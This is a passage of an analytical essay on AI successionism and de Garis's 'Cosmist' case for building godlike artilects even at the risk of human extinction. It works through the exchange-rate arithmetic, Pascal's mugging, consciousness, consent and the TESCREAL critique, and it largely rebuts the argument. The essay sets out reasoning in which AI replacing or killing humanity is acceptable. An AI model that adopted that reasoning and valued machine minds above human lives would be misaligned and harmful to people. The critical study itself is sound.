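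Counting public statements wouldn't settle how many AI researchers accept being replaced by AI. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, speakers left 42.5 per cent of the value judgements behind their arguments implicit, compared with about 9 per cent of the factual claims. A researcher who didn't mind being replaced could therefore discuss AI at length without revealing that view.

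In 2023, the largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and her colleagues, asked 2,778 of them how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. The questionnaire gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so successionists had no way to disagree and the survey couldn't have identified them. A better survey would ask separately about humans gradually choosing to become something else, humans dying out peacefully while AIs carry on, and AIs killing everyone. Someone who accepts the first may well reject the other two, while de Garis's Cosmists would risk the third.

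## What the cases share, and whether the argument holds

The cosmists, and the successionists who resemble them, want very different things for the people alive now.

| Who | What they value | What becomes of existing humans | Who bears the risk, and whether they agreed | Whether they need AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis | Godlike intelligence and power | Artilects may exterminate or ignore them | Everyone, including those who object | Yes |
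| Cyborgists | Becoming artilects themselves | They merge with machines or stay behind | Volunteers, but also people who refuse | Yes, inside their own heads |
| Fedorov | Every person who has ever lived | They stop dying and raise the dead | Everyone, as a duty | No |
| Tsiolkovsky | A universe where nothing suffers | Better descendants replace them | Those he thinks defective, who have no say | No |
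| Biocosmists | Each person's right to live forever | They live as long as they like | Nobody in particular | No |
| Goertzel and Prisco | Joy, growth and choice | They change or stay human, as they choose | Everyone; Goertzel hopes to persuade them | Yes |
| Verdon and bayeslord | Growth in energy use and intelligence | They get no special protection | Everyone; consent doesn't come up | Yes |
| Sutton | Progress towards greater intelligence | AIs or augmented humans succeed them | Everyone; he would prefer a voluntary change | Yes, or augmentation |
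| Faggella | Conscious minds that keep developing | They hand over to a worthy successor | Everyone; he wants them to be glad of it | Yes |

The plans of Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and the Biocosmists did not involve AI, and nothing in their work supports giving up humanity for machines. All the other projects in the table depend on AI, and each would also endanger people who want no part in it. Only Faggella makes people's willingness part of the goal itself.

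De Garis and his nearest allies do share an argument, though none of them has written it out in full. In its strongest form it runs:

1. The more capable a mind is, the more its existence is worth.
2. Artilects would be vastly more capable than people.
3. We can add up the worth of different beings, so a gain to some can make up for the loss of others.
4. Therefore, creating artilects would be worth more than humanity's survival.

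The next table gives each writer's position on the three premises. Several entries are inferences from what the writers say about other subjects.

| Who | A more capable mind is worth more | Artilects would be vastly more capable | Worth adds up and trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis | Yes | Yes | Yes, with misgivings |
| Verdon and bayeslord | Mostly | Yes | They don't say |
| Sutton | Partly | Yes | Only if people hold the universe back |
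| Faggella | Only if the mind is conscious | Yes | Yes, for a worthy successor |
| Goertzel | Partly, alongside joy and choice | Yes | Partly, as a weighted average |
| Tsiolkovsky | No, intelligence is a means | Only of living beings | Yes |
| Fedorov | No | He didn't consider it | No |
| Biocosmists | No | They didn't consider it | No |

Only de Garis accepts all three, yet in his book he says he is not the kind of fanatic who could calmly declare "I would sacrifice a billion human lives for one advanced artilect". If an artilect is worth a trillion trillion people, a billion lives are worth only a quadrillionth of an artilect, and the sacrifice is easily justified. He must therefore doubt either the number or the idea that lives can be traded this way.

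De Garis's Terrans would kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of other people, which he compares with Stalin's willingness to lose about 100,000 soldiers for each major city on the way to Berlin. So both camps in his war are willing to trade lives and disagree only about how many people an artilect is worth. Someone who thinks there are things nobody may do to a person for the sake of others would reject both the Cosmists' gamble and the Terrans' massacre.

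### The exchange rate

The premises don't yet establish the conclusion. If more capable minds are worth more, an artilect is worth more than one person, but it might still be worth less than eight billion. The argument needs a premise about how many human lives one artilect is worth.

Call that number V. Let N be the number of people alive, p the chance that an attempt produces an artilect, and q the chance that it kills everyone. If only total worth counts, the attempt is justified when

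pV > qN

Suppose that V is 10²⁴, the figure in the book, and N is 10¹⁰, slightly more than today's population. Then even certain extinction is acceptable as long as the chance of success is above 10⁻¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion. A Cosmist who believes this hardly needs to ask how dangerous artilects are. If an artilect is instead worth a million people, then even with success certain, the attempt is justified only if the risk of extinction is below one in ten thousand. Many people would call a million lives a very generous valuation of one machine, but under it the Cosmist has to prove that artilects are extremely safe, which is nearly what the Terrans demand.

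De Garis offers no argument for either a million or a trillion trillion. The book's figure equals both the number of atoms in a handheld artilect and the ratio of its speed to a brain's. In the 2001 essay, he says an asteroid can have a trillion trillion trillion atoms, and he values one artilect at the same number of people, or one human life per atom. He also says there that an orange has a trillion trillion atoms, as many as the handheld artilect.

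In his 2008 paper, de Garis sensibly asked philosophers to found a field called "artilect ethics", which would consider the rights of artilects relative to human beings. But he had already been answering the question of their relative rights for seven years by quoting his exchange rate between artilects and humans.

Cosmists could rightly object that nobody would stop at one artilect, and that ten thousand of them, worth a million people each, would match the whole of humanity. But humanity would go on too. If ten billion people at a time lived for 80 years each, about 10¹⁷ more people could live on the Earth in the next billion years. Counting all of them, an artilect worth 10²⁴ people would justify certain extinction only if its chance of success were above about one in eight million. If people settled other stars, future humanity could be worth more than the artilect. Nick Bostrom estimated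 in 2003 that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people at once, and ten generations of them would be worth as much as the artilect. Artilects would presumably spread as well, so the comparison would still depend on how much one of them is worth.

Cosmists can make a cleverer reply by appealing to uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is only one chance in a billion that the figure of 10²⁴ is right, and that otherwise an artilect is worth nothing. On average, an artilect is then still worth 10¹⁵ people, about 100,000 times the number alive. But a Terran can equally suggest that there is one chance in a billion that a person is worth 10²⁴ artilects, and nobody has given a reason why that is less likely. If unsupported numbers count, either side can win the argument by naming a larger one.

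Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back an enormous fortune tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can name a fortune big enough to make handing over the wallet look sensible. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay defending several futurist movements against their critics, Ozy Brennan points out that philosophers in those movements mostly regard such arguments as paradoxes to solve. Brennan argues that someone who thinks a genocide has one chance in a billion of preventing extinction should still refuse to commit it, because he is far more likely to be mistaken. The same goes for a Cosmist with a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance, since nobody's moral reasoning is nearly that reliable.

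The paradox has no comfortable solution, though, which helps the Cosmist a little. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose paper Brennan cites, showed that any theory of how to value risky prospects has one of three unattractive features. It recommends taking long shots like the mugger's, recommends turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or ranks options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A Cosmist who thinks artilects are likely to work isn't taking a long shot. The mugging objection therefore applies only to Cosmists who use the size of V to dismiss the risk, whereas the lack of any argument for V is a problem for every Cosmist.

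### Capable minds that feel nothing

A chess program can beat every living person, yet nobody grieves when its owner deletes it. Most people would say this is because the program has no experiences. If an artilect had none either, it could outthink humanity and still have no life of its own to lose, and the premise that worth rises with capability would be false.

De Garis expects his machines to be conscious. He argues that a baby is a collection of molecules that assembles itself into something intelligent and aware, so engineers who copy nature closely enough will eventually build something that is too. This is a fair reason to think that a machine built very much like a brain could be conscious, but such a machine would have roughly human abilities. The artilect gets its enormous speed from matter arranged in ways that no brain resembles, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Breeding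 circuits weakens the case further, because a circuit that feels something scores no better than one that does the same job without feeling anything.

Cosmists have a good answer, which is that a modest chance of consciousness is enough. If V, the number of people one artilect is worth, is 10²⁴ for a conscious artilect, and the chance that artilects are conscious is one in ten, V is still 10²³ on average. But this works only if V is so high that almost nothing could count against building artilects. If an artilect were worth a million people, the same doubt would cut the acceptable risk of extinction to one in 100,000.

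Cosmists can also deny that only conscious beings matter. In 1903 the British philosopher G. E. Moore imagined a beautiful world and an ugly one that nobody could ever see, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. If he was right, knowledge of the universe might be worth something even in a mind that felt nothing. Some people share Moore's judgement, but very few would let a child die so that an unseen planet could be beautiful. His example supports giving unconscious artilects some worth, but the Cosmist position requires them to be worth more than all of humanity.

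Even if artilects were conscious, de Garis's own remarks on "silicon rights" would raise a further difficulty. He imagines scanning a person's brain into a powerful computer and asks whether switching it off would be murder, and whether the copy should have the same rights as the original. If it should, and an engineer then moved it to a machine that runs a million times faster, few people would conclude that its right to live had become a million times stronger. The idea of silicon rights appeals because it treats minds as equals whatever they are made of, which fits badly with the claim that one mind can be worth a trillion trillion others.

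### Worth that levels off

Even if worth rises with capability, it might rise more and more slowly. The next table applies different rules for converting speed into worth to de Garis's handheld artilect, which runs 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain. Under the fourth-root rule, a mind has to run sixteen times as fast to be worth twice as much. Under the logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in speed adds the same amount of worth, starting from zero at one operation a second.

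| How worth rises with speed | People that one artilect is worth | Extinction risk that certain success would justify |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10²⁴ | Any |
| Square root | 10¹² | Any |
| Fourth root | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Logarithm | 2.5 | 1 in 4 billion |

Under all four rules, worth rises with capability, and artilects have far more capability than humans. A Cosmist who accepts the logarithmic rule can hold both premises, but his artilect would then be worth less than a family of three.

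It is hard to say which rule is nearest the truth, but comparisons between animals offer a clue. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated how much better or worse life can go for different species. Its middle estimate for a honeybee was about 7 per cent of the human range. A person has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a bee but, on these figures, is worth only about 14 times as much. If worth kept rising at that pace, a mind 10²⁴ times as powerful as ours would be worth roughly 400,000 people, and creating one for certain would justify an extinction risk of about one in 25,000. This number is unreliable because the bee estimate is very uncertain, neurons are not the same as speed, and the calculation extrapolates from a single comparison far beyond the data. The comparison is still better evidence than de Garis gives for his rate, and its result is close to the fourth-root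 rule.

The best Cosmist reply is that worth sometimes increases in jumps. Making a bacterium slightly more complicated doesn't increase its worth, yet somewhere between the bacteria in de Garis's story and Beethoven, life began to matter enormously. There may be another jump above us that we can't imagine, just as a bacterium can't imagine music.

There may be another jump in moral standing above persons, but it is equally possible that we have already made the last one. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan suggested in 2009 that being a person works like a threshold. On this view, anyone who can reason about how to live and answer for what they do has full moral standing, and being much better at these things adds nothing. People already treat Einstein and his postman as having equal moral standing. Buchanan's view may not hold for minds as strange as artilects, but ordinary moral practice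 supports it, while the only support for a higher jump is that we can't rule it out.

Cosmists could also avoid the problem by running a great many separate human-sized minds on the same hardware, since their worth would add up. But this is a reason to create a very large number of people, for instance uploaded ones. It is no reason to build a god or to lose the people who already exist.

### Whose gain and whose loss

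A patient who agrees to a painful operation gets the benefit later, so the pain is worth it for him. When one being suffers and another gains, the one who suffers is not compensated. The American philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that people who simply add up welfare ignore this difference. In 1974 Robert Nozick argued against adding up welfare by imagining a "utility monster", which gets so much more happiness than anyone else out of whatever it consumes that maximising total happiness would mean sacrificing everybody to it. De Garis recommends building an artilect that would be the same kind of monster.

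The objection isn't decisive, because a rescuer who can reach either one drowning swimmer or five should save the five. But the Cosmist is more like a surgeon who kills one patient for his organs, because building artilects would endanger people who were otherwise safe.

Consent could make risking everyone's lives acceptable, but Cosmists might reply that nobody ever asks for everyone's consent. Governments keep nuclear weapons, and scientists have taken risks that affected the whole planet. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and the public had no vote on the test. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

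The comparison shows that unanimous consent is too much to ask, but it doesn't help de Garis much. Compton's limit was more than 30 times as strict as the one-in-ten-thousand risk that an artilect worth a million people would justify, and the people he put at risk were, as he saw it, the same people he was trying to protect from Hitler. De Garis sets no limit, and he expects the benefit to go mainly to the artilects.

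A cleverer reply uses Harsanyi's test, in which you have an equal chance of being any one of ten billion people or the artilect that replaces them. Your chance of being the artilect is tiny, but if its life would be 10²⁴ times as good as a human life, it would be rational to accept the gamble. The Cosmist can then say that people would agree to artilects if they ignored which being they happened to be.

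However, people do know which beings they are, and an agreement someone would have made in an imaginary situation isn't one he has made. The test also counts the artilect as a party before anybody has built it. And the reply depends on how much better an artilect's life would be than a human's, because anyone who thought it would be only a million times as good as his own would turn the gamble down.

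People's obligations to each other add to the case against the trade. In his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice", the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought that if a human agreed to help them, it would be reasonable to ask, "Which side are you on?" Loyalty to other humans would not excuse tormenting the aliens, but it could certainly excuse declining to create them.

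The strongest Cosmist answer here is probably that everyone now alive will die anyway. If humanity faded out over two centuries because people chose to have fewer children and leave the world to artilects, nobody would be killed, and the people who would otherwise have been born have no more claim to exist than unbuilt artilects. This kind of succession is close to what Sutton would prefer.

Living people would still have something at stake. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that much of what people do, from cancer research to planting oaks, would lose its point for them if they knew that humanity would die out soon after they did. Artilects might satisfy some of this concern if they continued such projects, but de Garis says that nobody can know what they would care about. In any case, he would build them knowing that they might kill people who wanted to live, which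 is different from humanity choosing to die out gradually.

### Seven movements under one label

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres made a broader charge against this way of thinking in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped Goertzel's cosmism and transhumanism with five other movements under the acronym TESCREAL:

- Extropians want to settle space and to create or become new kinds of mind.
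- Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalists belong to a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better.
- Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can.
- Longtermists hold that our effects on the distant future matter enormously.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values that made AGI a dominant goal in AI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about their paper on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They distinguish two waves of eugenics, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to control who had children, sometimes by forced sterilisation. The later wave relies on genetic technology and parents' choices, and Gebru and Torres think the seven movements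 grew out of it.

Their other objection is that engineers can test a system built for a particular task but not one meant to do everything, because there is no list of what that system should and shouldn't do. They therefore want researchers to build systems with defined purposes.

Brennan accepts that the label describes some shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like believers in liberal democracy to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all the others. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows Gebru and Torres,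 similarly cautions in its notes that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

The cases support Gebru and Torres on one important point, that some longtermists and de Garis reason in the same way. Torres complains that for longtermists the worst thing about extinction is that trillions of future people would never be born, and that this could excuse harming people now. Longtermists who argue like that add up worth across beings and let large future numbers outweigh present lives, as de Garis does with artilects.

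Longtermists mostly count lives, whereas de Garis counts capability, and this leads them to opposite conclusions. Someone who counts future lives has an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction, which de Garis is willing to risk. Yudkowsky is a Terran by de Garis's definition, at least until someone can make superintelligence safe. A label that covers both Yudkowsky and Goertzel doesn't help predict who would build godlike AI at humanity's expense, the question on which de Garis expects the world to divide.

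The charge of eugenics fits Tsiolkovsky best, but Gebru and Torres are writing about a later movement, and Goertzel opposes force. De Garis ranks beings by intelligence, as eugenicists did, and suspects that brighter people are more likely to become Cosmists. However, he doesn't use the ranking to set some people above others, because he thinks everyone is equally insignificant next to an artilect. An idea can also be true despite disreputable origins. The examples of chess programs and honeybees make it doubtful that capability determines worth, whether or not eugenicists held that premise.

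The engineering objection is more useful, and it applies whatever the builders believe. At a moderate exchange rate, the decision to build depends on the chance that artilects succeed and the chance that they kill us. If a machine meant to do everything can't be tested, nobody can estimate either probability well enough to justify going ahead.

Brennan's reply also blurs some differences by calling cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism. That is fair to Prisco, who uses both names for himself. It doesn't fit de Garis, who gave up the idea of becoming an artilect, and it fits Fedorov even less.

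Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts. People who think AI could kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, those who don't think so worry about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is a good account of most arguments about AI risk. Brennan adds that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people, so the philosophy has not led them to abandon the living. But the claim about facts does not fit de Garis. He values artilects so much more than humans that, by his reasoning, someone should build one whether they put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent or 90 per cent, so no discovery about the danger would be likely to change a Cosmist's mind.
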